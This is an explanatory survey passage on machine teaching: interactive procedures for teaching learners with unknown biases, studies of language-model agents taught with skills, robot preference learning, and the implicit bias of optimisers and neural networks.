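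Dividing individual lessons equally can also leave every learner short of the target when the teacher has too few lessons. Suppose ten of Taşkesen's learners each need four lessons and the teacher has time for 30. Giving each learner three lessons would get none of them to the target, while giving four lessons each to seven learners would get all seven there.

For a single learner of unknown type, the distribution describes the teacher's beliefs, and the average standard allows a small chance of a large error. A teacher who thinks there is a 1% chance that the learner's prior guess is 20, and otherwise expects 10, can again stop after showing −10.1. But if 30% of such learners actually have a guess of 20, the expected squared error is about 7.4, roughly thirty times the tolerance. The nine examples chosen for the worst case keep the expected squared error at 0.25 whatever the probabilities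 are.

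## Finding out the learner's bias by testing it

A teacher who isn't sure whether a learner's prior guess is 10 or 20 can often ask. Once the learner replies, a single example can replace the nine that would cover every guess in between. Asking a learner about its hypothesis class is harder, because few people could list the rules they are considering. But the teacher doesn't need the list and can instead watch which objects the learner gets wrong and correct the recurring mistakes.

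### Correcting the most persistent mistakes

Dasgupta and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for a teacher who knows only that the learner is consistent and that its class contains the target and has at most N rules. The teacher still faces the set-cover problem of eliminating every wrong rule with few examples, but discovers the wrong rules only as the learner proposes them, one at a time. Dasgupta and colleagues showed that the teacher can run an existing algorithm for this "online" form of set cover by probing the learner.

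With m objects, the teacher starts by giving each object a weight of 1/m. The teacher also draws a random number for each object, which will serve as its trigger. The triggers come from an exponential distribution with an average of 1/ln(N/δ), where δ is the risk of failure that the teacher accepts. The teacher then repeats four steps:

1. Test the learner's current rule on every object.
2. Stop if the learner gets them all right.
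3. Otherwise, add up the weights of the objects it got wrong, and keep doubling those weights until their total is at least 1.
4. Show the learner the correct label of any object whose weight has just passed its trigger.

Suppose the examples are the numbers 1 to 10, the target is "6 or more" and the learner considers the ten thresholds. The teacher knows that there are at most ten rules, but not that they are thresholds, and accepts a 10% risk of failure. If the learner begins with "3 or more", it is wrong on 3, 4 and 5. The weights of these three numbers start at 0.1 each, and two doublings bring them to 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. Each of the three then has an 84% chance of having passed its trigger.

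Suppose that the weights of 3 and 4 pass their triggers and the weight of 5 doesn't. The teacher labels 3 and 4 "no", and the learner moves to "5 or more", which is wrong only on 5. Two more doublings raise the weight of 5 to 1.6, which passes its trigger with a probability of over 99%. A fully informed teacher would have chosen 5 and 6 as the two examples. Every threshold that is too low gets 5 wrong, so the weight of 5 rises whenever the learner proposes one. The weight of 6 rises in the same way when the learner proposes a threshold that is too high.

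### How many examples the procedure needs

Dasgupta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner reaches the target, and that the expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t·log₂(2m))·ln(N/δ),

where t is the number of examples that a teacher who knew the class would need. Leaving δ aside, this is of order t·log m·log N.

The proof follows the weights of the t objects in a smallest teaching set. Every wrong rule misclassifies at least one of them, because otherwise the set could not eliminate that rule. Each round of doubling therefore doubles the weight of at least one of these objects. A weight starts at 1/m and never exceeds 2, so it can double at most log₂(2m) times, and there can be at most t·log₂(2m) rounds. The total weight of all the objects starts at 1, and each round adds at most 1 to it. The expected number of examples is at most ln(N/δ) times the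 final total.

A lower average trigger would make the teacher show more examples than necessary. A higher one would make it too likely that the learner proposes a wrong rule whose mistakes have a total weight of 1 but have set off no trigger. With the average chosen here, this happens to any particular rule with probability at most δ/N, so the probability that it happens to at least one of the N rules is at most δ.

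For thresholds on 1,000 points, t is 2 and N is 1,001, so with δ = 0.1 the bound is about 211 examples. A teacher who knows the class needs two examples, while an oblivious teacher, who doesn't know it, may have to label all 1,000 points. For a million points, the bound is still only about 690. When the objects come from a distribution and the learner is allowed to get a fraction ε of them wrong, the number of examples grows with the square of log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for an oblivious teacher.

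The bound is much weaker for a teacher who has little idea how many rules the learner considers. On 1,000 points, a class with a VC dimension of 10 may contain more than 10²³ different rules. Allowing for that many raises the bound to about 1,290 examples, even if two would be enough, and labeling every point would take only 1,000. If the teacher allows for too few rules, the procedure can stall, because the learner may propose a wrong rule whose mistakes already weigh 1 or more but have not set off a trigger. The teacher can detect this because the tests still turn up mistakes.

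The bound also covers the worst-case learner, which always proposes whichever rule still fits the examples and slows the teacher down most. Cicalese and colleagues proved better bounds for two kinds of learner that are easier to teach. One prefers rules close to its current one, and the other can supply rules picked at random from those that fit the examples.

Random picks help because they show the teacher how common each mistake is among the surviving rules. If the threshold learner supplies many random picks before it has seen any examples, about half will be wrong on 5, and fewer on any other number. The teacher can label 5 "no" and ask again. About four in five of the new picks will be wrong on 6, more than on any other number, and labelling 6 "yes" leaves only the target. The teacher has then found the ideal pair without knowing that the learner uses thresholds.

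Cicalese and colleagues also studied interactive teaching for learners whose class doesn't contain the target.

### How many questions the teacher must ask

The procedure needs fewer examples because it asks the learner many questions. In the case with 1,000 points, the teacher tests the learner on every point in each of up to about 20 rounds, which requires up to about 20,000 answers. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore consider the procedure better suited to machine learners than to people.

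They also proved that a teacher who wants certainty must ask about or label every object. If the target is "never yes" and the teacher has done neither for object 37, the teacher can't rule out that the learner considers "only 37", even if it has answered correctly about every other object.

A teacher who can accept a small error needs far fewer questions than one who needs certainty. If a learner correctly answers all 300 randomly drawn questions, the teacher can be 95% confident that the learner's error rate on objects from the same source is below 1%.

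Learners that can say when they are unsure need less questioning. In a second procedure, the learner answers "yes" or "no" only when all the rules in its version space agree, and otherwise answers "don't know". A machine can do this by searching for a rule that fits all its examples plus a "yes" on the new object, and for one that fits them plus a "no". If it finds both, it answers "don't know". The teacher goes through the objects once in random order and labels those for which the learner answers "don't know".

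For this procedure, the expected number of examples is at most

2 + θ·ln(m)·ln(N·m),

where θ is the *disagreement coefficient*. To calculate it, take all the rules that are wrong on at most r objects, count the objects that at least one of them gets wrong, and divide by r. The disagreement coefficient is the largest value this ratio takes for any r. For thresholds it is 2, because a threshold that is wrong on at most r points can only be wrong on the r nearest points on either side of the boundary.

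With 1,000 points the formula gives about 193 examples, only slightly fewer than 211, but for thresholds the true number is much smaller. The learner is unsure about a point only if it lies closer to the boundary than every point already labelled on its side. With 500 points on each side in random order, this happens about 14 times on average. The teacher asks only 1,000 questions, one for each point.

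Dasgupta and colleagues doubt that people can report their uncertainty this precisely. They suggest that a person might instead answer "don't know" when the rules they find plausible disagree substantially.

### Shrinking training sets

A teacher who can test a learner can also use the first procedure to look for a small subset of a data set that trains the learner as well as the whole set does. Dasgupta and colleagues tried this with support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on certain training points, called support vectors. Training on the support vectors alone therefore gives the same boundary as training on all the points.

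One data set consisted of 4,000 points in two interlocking crescents, or "moons". The full set had 123 support vectors, and the procedure found a teaching set of 19 points. The teacher gave these points in five batches, and the first batch, with only two points, brought the accuracy above 75%. On MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the procedure chose 4,445 images, compared with 32,320 support vectors. All but 88 of the chosen images were support vectors.

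Some of the saving probably comes from the procedure's lower standard. It stopped once its accuracy was within 0.01 of the original classifier's, whereas the support vectors reproduce that classifier exactly.

Using fewer examples doesn't necessarily save time either. *Time-Constrained Learning* (Filho, Laber and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the version of the procedure that Cicalese and colleagues had tested on real data. With two learners that combine many decision trees, that version had needed significantly fewer examples than random sampling to reach a given accuracy on the training set. But when Filho and colleagues limited the total training time, it did worse than random sampling. This is because it adds only a few examples per round, and in each round the learner must train again and the teacher must test it on all the data.

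For example, suppose that training on n examples takes n² units of time and the limit is a million units in total. A teacher who adds one example per round reaches a training set on the order of 100 examples, while one who doubles the set each round reaches one on the order of 1,000.

Filho and colleagues therefore designed a teacher that doubles the training set each round. One fifth of the new examples are ones the learner got wrong, and the rest are random. They kept that share low because a training set full of difficult cases no longer resembles the population the learner will face. Across five learners and 20 data sets, this teacher consistently did better than both random sampling and the set-cover procedure. Some testing was therefore worth the time it took, but only when combined with many random examples.

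### Asking for an estimate before every example

For learners that estimate an average, a question can reveal the size and direction of the error, which is much more informative than a list of wrong answers. Melo and colleagues designed a teacher who asks for the learner's current estimate u before each example. After n examples, a Bayesian learner gives its estimate the weight of w + n examples, where w is the weight of its prior guess. The teacher, who assumes a weight of w′, shows

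x = t + (w′ + n)(t − u),

which would bring the learner exactly to the target t if w′ were right. It no longer matters what the teacher originally believed about the prior guess, because the learner's reply replaces that belief.

If w′ is wrong, each example multiplies the error by (w − w′)/(w + n + 1). Suppose the target is 0, the learner's prior guess is 2 with a weight of w = 3, and the teacher assumes w′ = 1. Over five examples, the error falls from 2 to 1, 0.4, 0.13, 0.04 and then 0.01. A teacher who knows the prior guess but never asks another question still has an error of 0.5 after five examples, and needs almost 400 to reach 0.01. In a simulation by Melo and colleagues, four examples with questions achieved what took 20 examples without them.

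Asking doesn't protect the teacher from every mistake. If the learner's initial guess has a weight of 1 and the teacher assumes 10, the estimate goes from 2 to −9, then 27, then about −61, because the teacher overcorrects by a larger amount each time. A teacher who overcorrected once and then repeated the target would have an error of only 4.5 after three examples. The factor multiplying the error eventually drops below 1, so the interactive teacher still does better in the long run, as Melo and colleagues concluded. But this teacher could improve by also using the replies to work out the weight. The first example, −20, moved the learner from 2 to −9, halfway between 2 and −20, which is only possible if the initial guess had a weight of 1.

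Noisy replies are another limit. Each correction leaves an error about as large as the noise in the latest reply, so the error disappears only if the noise also disappears. Melo and colleagues assumed that the noise shrinks towards zero over time.

They then tested the method on 62 engineering students, who had to estimate the average monthly rent of a one-bedroom apartment in an unnamed American city. In each round, a student gave an estimate and then saw an example rent. The task ended when the estimate was within $50 of the target or after 30 rounds. Each student did the task for three cities, with averages of $500, $1,000 and $1,500.

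For 22 students, the program used every estimate to choose the next rent. For another 20, it inferred the student's prior from the first three estimates and ignored the rest. The remaining 20 saw random rents with the right average and a standard deviation of $300.

After eight rounds, students had significantly smaller errors if the program kept using their estimates than if it stopped using them (p = 0.03) or if the rents were random (p < 0.001). The differences were still significant after 30 rounds. Results for the program that stopped using estimates were closer to those for random rents than to those for the fully interactive program. Since that program had also begun by asking questions, the advantage seems to come from continuing to ask them rather than from one initial test.

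The students believed they were seeing real rents, but in the interactive condition the program made them up. It added a small random amount to make the rents more believable and never set one below $100. A teacher limited to true examples can't overshoot as freely, so the result may not apply to such teaching.

### When the learner sees different features

A teacher can sometimes make up for not knowing the learner's features by asking the learner for predictions. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied a learner that predicts with a weighted sum of its features and updates the weights by gradient steps. The teacher describes the same objects with different features and can't see the learner's weights, but knows how the learner updates them. The teacher also has to know that a fixed linear conversion exists between the two sets of features,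 but not what the conversion is.

The teacher begins with an "exam" that collects the learner's predictions. Suppose the teacher describes objects by two numbers, and the learner predicts 3 for the object (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1). In the teacher's terms, it behaves like a learner with weights of 3 and −1. Liu and colleagues call this translation the *virtual learner*. The teacher picks the example that would bring the virtual learner closest to the target and shows it to the real learner.

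If the learner replies with numbers, d suitable questions are enough to recover the virtual learner exactly, where d is the number of features. If the conversion between the features preserves lengths and angles, the teacher needs only one exam, because the real and virtual learners then change in the same way. Otherwise the teacher has to repeat the exam before each example, but can reuse the same questions. In both cases, under further conditions on the conversion, the number of teaching examples grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated distance from the target.

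Yes-or-no replies give the teacher much less information. With them, the teacher can recover the weights only approximately, and the number of questions needed grows roughly as d². The teacher must already know the weights' overall size, because doubling every weight changes none of the answers. If the examples must also come from a fixed pool, the method may not work at all.

The same approach can measure the learning rate, which is dangerous to guess. The teacher estimates the learner's weights, shows one random example, estimates the weights again, and compares the change with the one the update rule predicts. With 24 features and numerical replies, this takes 48 questions and one example.

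Liu and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten sevens and nines. The teacher and the learner each described an image by 24 numbers, using different random combinations of its pixels, and the learner answered only "seven" or "nine". The teacher did about as well as one who could see the learner's weights and features. It did better at first, but later fell behind as errors in the virtual learner began to matter. The learner learned faster from either teacher than from random examples. However, the comparison counted only teaching examples, not the questions the teacher asked before each one.

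A teacher may not need to finish testing the learner before starting to teach. In *Online Machine Teaching under Learner Uncertainty*, Martin Urcelay, Bloch and Rozell (2025) analysed a teacher who doesn't know a gradient learner's starting weights and estimates the learner's state while teaching. The learner's error fell exponentially with the number of examples, much as it would with a fully informed teacher. Estimating while teaching also did better than estimating first and teaching afterwards.

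### Teaching language-model agents

Testing can also show a teacher why a learner fails. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Teaching the Harness*, studied this with language models acting as agents inside a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and limits how many actions it may take. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote short procedures called skills, which the harness added to the prompt of a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Skills are advice rather than labelled examples, but the teacher still has to guess what the learner will do with them.

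The study compared two kinds of teacher. Both saw the tasks the student had failed and a record of its attempts. The student-aware teacher also kept a model of the student, which included hypotheses about why it failed. It tested these hypotheses with probes, such as the same task in several sizes. A new skill entered the library only if it raised the student's success on a few development tasks.

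Liu and Wu repeated the experiment four times, each time testing the student on 60 new tasks with two attempts at each. The student succeeded in 75.0% of attempts without skills, 81.0% with skills from the teacher that had no student model, and 86.5% with skills from the student-aware teacher. The student-aware teacher did better in all four runs, but its lead ranged from 0.8 to 10 percentage points. The lead was largest on tasks with many steps, such as restocking an inventory. On arithmetic, the other teacher did slightly better.

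A smaller pair of models, Qwen3-14B teaching Qwen3-8B, shows how a probe can help. The student kept running out of actions on the inventory task, where it had to restock every item below a certain level. It might have misread the task, overlooked an item or worked too slowly. The teacher varied the number of items and found that the student succeeded with two and failed with five or more, which suggested that the limit on actions was the problem. It then wrote a skill that fetched all the stock levels in a single query, and success on inventory tasks rose from 8% to 92%. The teacher without a student model advised checking the items one by one, and success fell to 0%.

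Liu and Wu also gave the student-aware teacher one of two false descriptions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which it could not revise. One described a leading model that hardly had to worry about limits on actions, and the other described a tiny model that needed help with everything. Together, the teachers proposed 48 skills, and none passed the admission test. The students finished with success rates of 75.0% and 79.2%, within the range of untaught students. The false descriptions removed most or all of the benefit but did no visible harm, because the teacher had to try each skill on the real student before keeping it. Both descriptions were extreme, however, and a subtler error might produce skills that pass the test for the wrong reasons.

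Knowing the student did not always help. The smallest student, Qwen3-1.7B, succeeded in 11.7% of attempts with or without teaching. Two stronger students, GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.8-Flash, succeeded in almost 90% of attempts without skills and gained about as much from either kind of teacher.

### When the learner corrects the teacher

What a teacher learns from testing can go out of date, for instance if someone else teaches the learner later. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, have the learner go first instead of the teacher. Their learner is a robot that infers people's preferences from pairs of arrangements, one better than the other. Each pair rules out some preferences the robot had considered possible.

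They measure in bits how far a teacher has fallen behind the robot. If another teacher's pair has ruled out three quarters of the possibilities, a teacher who missed it is two bits behind, because that teacher still allows for four times as many possibilities as the robot does. The teacher may use a turn to rule out preferences the robot has already rejected.

To prevent this, the robot begins each of the teacher's turns with an "understanding statement", a pair of arrangements that shows something it has learned, such as that the cup goes to the right of the plate. Mirenzi and Admoni compared two ways of choosing the statement. In the first, the robot summarised its average belief. In the second, it estimated what the teacher currently thought it knew and picked the pair that would correct that impression the most.

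In simulations, four teachers took turns of two rounds each, and the preferences depended on 10 to 30 features. To reach a set level of agreement with the true preferences, the robot needed a number of rounds proportional to the number of features. The table gives the figures for 20 features, calculated from the reported rates.

| Who chooses the pairs | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| The robot | 32 |
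| Teachers who always know what the robot has learned | 16 |
| Teachers who see only their own lessons | 22 |
| The same teachers, with statements aimed at their errors | 19 |

Statements aimed at the teachers' errors thus recovered about half of the loss caused by the outdated models. Statements of the robot's average belief did not help when there were 20 or more features. Even teachers with outdated models taught the robot faster than it learned by choosing its own questions. A question whose answer the robot can't predict yields at most one bit on average, while a teacher who knows the answer can choose a pair that rules out more than half of the possibilities.

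Mirenzi and Admoni then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person alternated with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot ended up closer to the true preferences when its statements targeted the person's errors than when it made no statements or stated its average belief. These effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations. During people's own turns, the robot made more progress with targeted statements than with none, but not significantly more than with statements of its average belief. The robot had to assume that people updated their picture of it exactly as intended, which may partly explain the modest results.

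### Mistakes that a test misses

A test can only reveal mistakes on the objects it includes. If the target is "6 or more" and the teacher asks about 1 to 9, a learner using the rule "last digit 6 or more" answers every question correctly. The two rules first differ at 10, and a teacher who has never thought of this kind of learner has no particular reason to ask about that number.

Random questions don't depend on the teacher's imagination, but they are unlikely to include rare cases. If one object in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, 300 random questions have only a 3% chance of including one. They also give assurance only about objects from the same source. Liu and Wu found that repeated tests of the same ability can give different results. In one probe, the student handled an inventory of eight items and failed with twelve, but a later probe found no failure at any size tested.

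Examples chosen by testing one learner may also fail to teach another. The first procedure of Dasgupta and colleagues stops as soon as the learner answers correctly, even if other rules still fit the examples. For instance, if the target is the empty set, a learner that prefers the empty set passes the first test and gets no examples, but a learner that prefers {3} would need some. The procedure for learners that report uncertainty avoids this problem by continuing until only the target fits. Its examples work for every consistent learner with the same class, though it may need many more.

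The skills that Liu and Wu collected also became less useful when two students swapped libraries. When the harness picked the skills for each task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 93.3% of attempts with its own library, 83.3% with the one written for Gemini-3.8-Flash, and 79.2% without skills. Gemini-3.8-Flash succeeded in 93.3% with its own library, 90.0% with DeepSeek's, and 87.5% without skills. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to pick from Gemini's library itself, its success rate was 75.0%, slightly lower than with no skills.

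## What is known about the inductive bias of neural networks

A neural network computes its answers from numbers called weights, and training changes the weights until the answers match the examples. Modern networks have so many weights that they can fit even randomly assigned labels, as Madhow and Wang (2026) note in *Deep lifts*.

A network that can fit any labelling of its training images has no useful teaching set under the classical definition. A teacher with a pool of 60,000 images has to label every one, just as the teacher who allows for all 1,024 rules on ten numbers has to label all ten. Even then, the labels may not determine how the network classifies a new image.

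In practice, networks often label new images correctly after far fewer examples. They can do this only because training favours some of the rules that fit the examples over others. This implicit bias comes from the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the starting weights and any pretraining. It plays the same role as the learner's preference order in preference-based teaching, but nobody has written it down, so the teacher has to infer it from theory or experiments.

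### Linear classifiers

Implicit bias is best understood for linear classifiers. These multiply each feature of an object x by a weight, add up the results to get w·x, and label the object positive if the sum is above zero. Training usually minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), where y is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. If some linear rule fits all the examples, this loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues, although only their direction affects the labels.

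Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction with the largest value of

min over the examples of y(w·x) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of w. This quantity is the Euclidean margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. As the weights grow, each example's influence on the next step shrinks roughly as e^(−y(w·x)), so the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate. The result holds for any starting weights, provided the steps are small enough.

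The direction of the weights converges very slowly, though. After t steps, the loss is on the order of 1/t, but the distance from the final direction typically shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps.

Other optimisers lead to other rules. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, studied steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size. Gradient descent is the version that measures size by ordinary length. With another measure of size, or norm, steepest descent on the logistic loss converges to the rule with the largest margin in that norm. For example, a method that changes every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of the loss's slope to choose between up and down, corresponds to the max norm, where the margin is y(w·x) divided by the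 largest absolute weight.

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers in deep learning, behaves similarly. It divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent slopes, so all weights move by similar amounts. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam tends to the largest max-norm margin without the small constant that normally keeps the division stable.

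### Two examples that leave the choice to the optimiser

Suppose the target rule has weights (3, 1), and the teacher shows the object (3, 1) labelled positive and (−3, −1) labelled negative. A learner with weights (w₁, w₂) classifies each example correctly exactly when 3w₁ + w₂ > 0, which is true for half of all weight directions.

When the weights must have length 1, 3w₁ + w₂ is largest in the direction (3, 1), so gradient descent learns the target. When neither weight may exceed 1, the sum is largest at (1, 1), so a sign-based method learns that rule instead. If both weights start at zero, the two methods differ from the first step, because gradient descent changes the weights in the ratio 3 to 1 and the sign-based method changes them equally.

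Both rules fit every example, but they disagree on the object (1, −2). The weights (3, 1) give it a score of 1, which makes its label positive, while (1, 1) gives it −1, a negative label. If objects are equally likely to lie in any direction, the rules disagree on about 15% of them.

Knowing the optimiser may not be enough to predict the learned rule. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) studies Adam with its stability constant ε included. While the slopes are much larger than ε, Adam acts like a sign-based method and comes close to the largest max-norm margin. Once the slopes are much smaller than ε, its steps become proportional to the slopes, as in gradient descent, and the weights begin to turn towards the direction with the largest Euclidean margin.

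The turn can take an extremely long time. If the step sizes shrink as 1/√t, the type of step changes after on the order of log(1/ε)² steps, but the number of steps needed to reach a given Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε. In the two-example case, with ε at a common default of 10⁻⁸ and momentum ignored, the weights reach about (4.6, 4.6) before the type of step changes. The label of (1, −2) changes to positive only when the weights reach about (18.4, 9.2). By then the slopes are so small that the step sizes have to add up to roughly 10¹⁹, which no real training run will reach. Fan and Szepesvári point out that where such a turn happens, it can improve or worsen the answers on new objects long after the learner has fitted every example.

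Adam's inductive bias also depends on how many examples it processes at a time. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam provably maximises the Euclidean margin if it updates the weights after each example, whereas it maximises the max-norm margin if it processes all the examples at once. Signum, a sign-based optimiser, maximises the max-norm margin either way.

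The loss function can also affect which solution gradient descent finds. Gunasekar and colleagues explain that with squared error, which gradient descent can reduce to zero, the weights settle at the perfect fit closest to where they started. Suppose the only example is the object (1, 2) with the value 1. Gradient descent ends at weights (0.2, 0.4) if it starts from (0, 0), but at (0.6, 0.2) if it starts from (1, 1). The two learners then predict 0.2 and 0.6 for the object (1, 0). Repeating the example won't change these predictions, because both learners already fit it exactly.

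### Examples on both sides of the boundary

A teacher can make most of these differences irrelevant by choosing other examples. Suppose the teacher shows (1, −2.9) labelled positive and (1, −3.1) labelled negative. A rule that fits both must satisfy

2.9w₂ < w₁ < 3.1w₂,

so w₂ is positive and the ratio of w₁ to w₂ lies between 2.9 and 3.1. Every such rule is within 0.6 degrees of (3, 1) and disagrees with it on at most about 0.3% of directions. The optimiser's preference can only decide among these nearly identical rules. (Here the Euclidean and max-norm margins are both largest at exactly (3, 1), but the teacher doesn't have to know that.)

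In general, a teacher should place examples close to the boundary on both sides, as in the cut-off example from *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, so that the learner's bias has little effect on where the learner draws the boundary.

This protection requires more examples as the number of features grows. With d features, the teacher needs at least d examples to confine every consistent linear rule to a narrow range of directions. With fewer, some change to the weights leaves the scores on all the examples the same, so the learner could make that change arbitrarily large. But *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) proved that a single example can teach any linear boundary through the origin to a support vector machine, a learner known to favour a large Euclidean margin. For images with 784 pixels, not knowing the optimiser therefore raises the number of examples needed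 from one to at least 784.

The single example would often fail with a sign-based learner. If that learner starts from zero and sees only one example, its nonzero weights all end up the same size, so it can't learn (3, 1).

Examples close to the boundary are also harder to fit. Starting from zero, gradient descent labels (3, 1) and (−3, −1) correctly after one step. With the closer pair, its first step goes in the direction (0, 1), which mislabels (1, −2.9), and with a step size of 0.5 it takes more than 200 steps to label both correctly. A teacher who stops training early may therefore lose the guarantee, which covers only rules that fit the examples. The closer pair is also more sensitive to small errors in how the learner perceives the objects, like the points 0.499 and 0.501 in the earlier example.

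Deep networks are hard to teach by example mainly because their decision boundaries can bend. Two examples on either side of a straight line limit how the whole line can tilt, but a flexible boundary can pass between them and go almost anywhere else. A teacher would have to place examples all along the boundary, and if the network can fit any labels, the teacher would need the whole pool. To use fewer examples, the teacher must know something about which boundaries training tends to produce.

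### A preference for simple rules

Some of the margin results extend to deep networks. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) generalises the analysis of steepest descent to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. For gradient descent on such networks, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the weights tend to a point that meets the standard conditions for a largest Euclidean margin, though meeting them does not guarantee the largest margin. The results are also about the size of the weights, and it is often hard to tell from this how the network will label new objects. *Flavors of Margin* describes Adam's bias in deep networks as poorly understood.

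*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises several studies of which rules a network computes when its weights are set at random. The studies found a strong skew towards simple rules, with a rule's probability falling roughly exponentially as its description gets longer.

A toy calculation shows how such a skew can arise. Suppose a unit inside a network has ten incoming connections and one outgoing connection, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. If the outgoing weight is 0, the unit has no effect, so its incoming weights can take any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 settings without changing the rule. A rule that requires the unit typically requires one particular setting of its weights. With random weights, a given rule that works without the unit is therefore tens of thousands of times as likely as a given rule that requires it.

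Madhow and Wang used a more general version of this idea to study what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks weights at random from all the settings that fit the examples. This rule can't be run on a realistic network, but studying it shows how much generalisation the architecture can produce without an optimiser.

Suppose a fraction p of all weight settings compute the target, and call a rule bad if its error is above 5%. A bad rule fits n random examples with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. Among the settings that fit, the expected share that compute bad rules is therefore at most 0.95ⁿ/p. Even if p is 10⁻³⁰, about 1,440 examples bring that share below 1%.

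Madhow and Wang proved a result of this kind for networks whose weights can take any value within a fixed range. If a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, then a random fit in a larger network of width W and depth D has an error on the order of

w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the product is 300,000, whereas the larger network has about 9 million weights. The result also covers training sets with some wrong labels, although the guarantee gets weaker as their number grows.

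These arguments assume that the examples are random. A bad rule is unlikely to fit many random examples, but it may easily fit a few chosen by hand. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a small teaching set, even if the learner prefers simple rules in exactly the way the theorem describes.

### How much the architecture explains

Pakman and colleagues compared how well such random fits and trained networks do. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, nearly all in fully connected layers, and each weight was either −1 or 1. The task was to sort images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes, given 30, 300 or 600 training images.

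The researchers estimated how many of the networks that fitted all the training images reached each level of accuracy on new images. Guessing weights until a network fitted would have taken far too long, so they used a random walk developed in physics for estimating how common rare states are. The table gives the most common accuracy level for their basic network, next to the average accuracy after gradient-based training with Adam.

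| Training images | Digits, random fit | Digits, trained | Clothing, random fit | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Guessing the label would give 10% accuracy, so the architecture alone accounts for a good deal of the accuracy. The optimiser adds most when examples are scarce. Across three networks and two data sets, its advantage at 600 images was always less than half its advantage at 30. Pakman and colleagues suggest this is why earlier studies disagreed about the optimiser's importance, since some used at most 32 examples and others used many more.

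Knowing only the architecture helps least when there are few examples, and a teacher usually wants to use few. However, the study used small networks with two-valued weights, which the researchers caution differ from typical networks. The training images were also not chosen for teaching.

### Where the theory stops

Classical learning theory measures the simplicity of a whole class of rules and proves that learners with a simple class generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of explanations for why networks generalise, identifies the lack of a comparable proof in many newer accounts, which measure the simplicity of the individual rule a network learns. Madhow and Wang's theorem partly fills this gap, but only for a learner that picks its weights at random.

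It is also unclear which measure of simplicity a teacher should use. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects two of them by showing that keeping a network's weights as small as possible amounts to strongly preferring rules that a short program can compute. But no general method can find the length of the shortest program, so a teacher can't always use this result to tell which of two rules is simpler. Ordinary training also may not find the smallest weights that fit the examples.

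What counts as simple for a network also depends on its design. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reports an argument that the preference for simplicity comes from ReLU, a standard function that networks apply at each unit. According to that argument, the preference suits image classification much better than learning from tables of data.

### When several features predict the label

In many training sets, more than one feature predicts the label, and the teacher may care which one the network uses. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on this question in which each object had two coordinates, either of which was enough to predict its label. A single cut separated the two classes along one coordinate, but the other required two cuts because the classes lay in three alternating slabs.

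Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, relied on the coordinate that could separate the classes with a single cut. They did so even when the coordinate divided into slabs offered a larger margin, meaning a greater distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. A teacher who expected the network to maximise the margin would therefore have predicted the wrong feature.

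If the teacher wants the network to use the slabs, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help, because both features predict the label correctly on all of them. The teacher needs examples on which the two features predict different labels. To choose them, the teacher must have thought of the other feature, as with the learner that looked only at last digits.

A general bias toward simple features doesn't always determine which feature a network relies on. Two networks with the same architecture, optimiser and training data can differ in how much they rely on a shortcut.

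### Identical training with different random seeds

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, investigated what happens when only the seed changes.

In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted ones.

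D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*, meaning that several rules fit the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and arbitrary details of training decide between them. They also found it in language models. They pretrained BERT, a model from 2018, with five different seeds, and then fine-tuned each version (trained it further on a specific task) 20 times. On one task, working out which person a pronoun referred to, all 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% of the ordinary test cases right.

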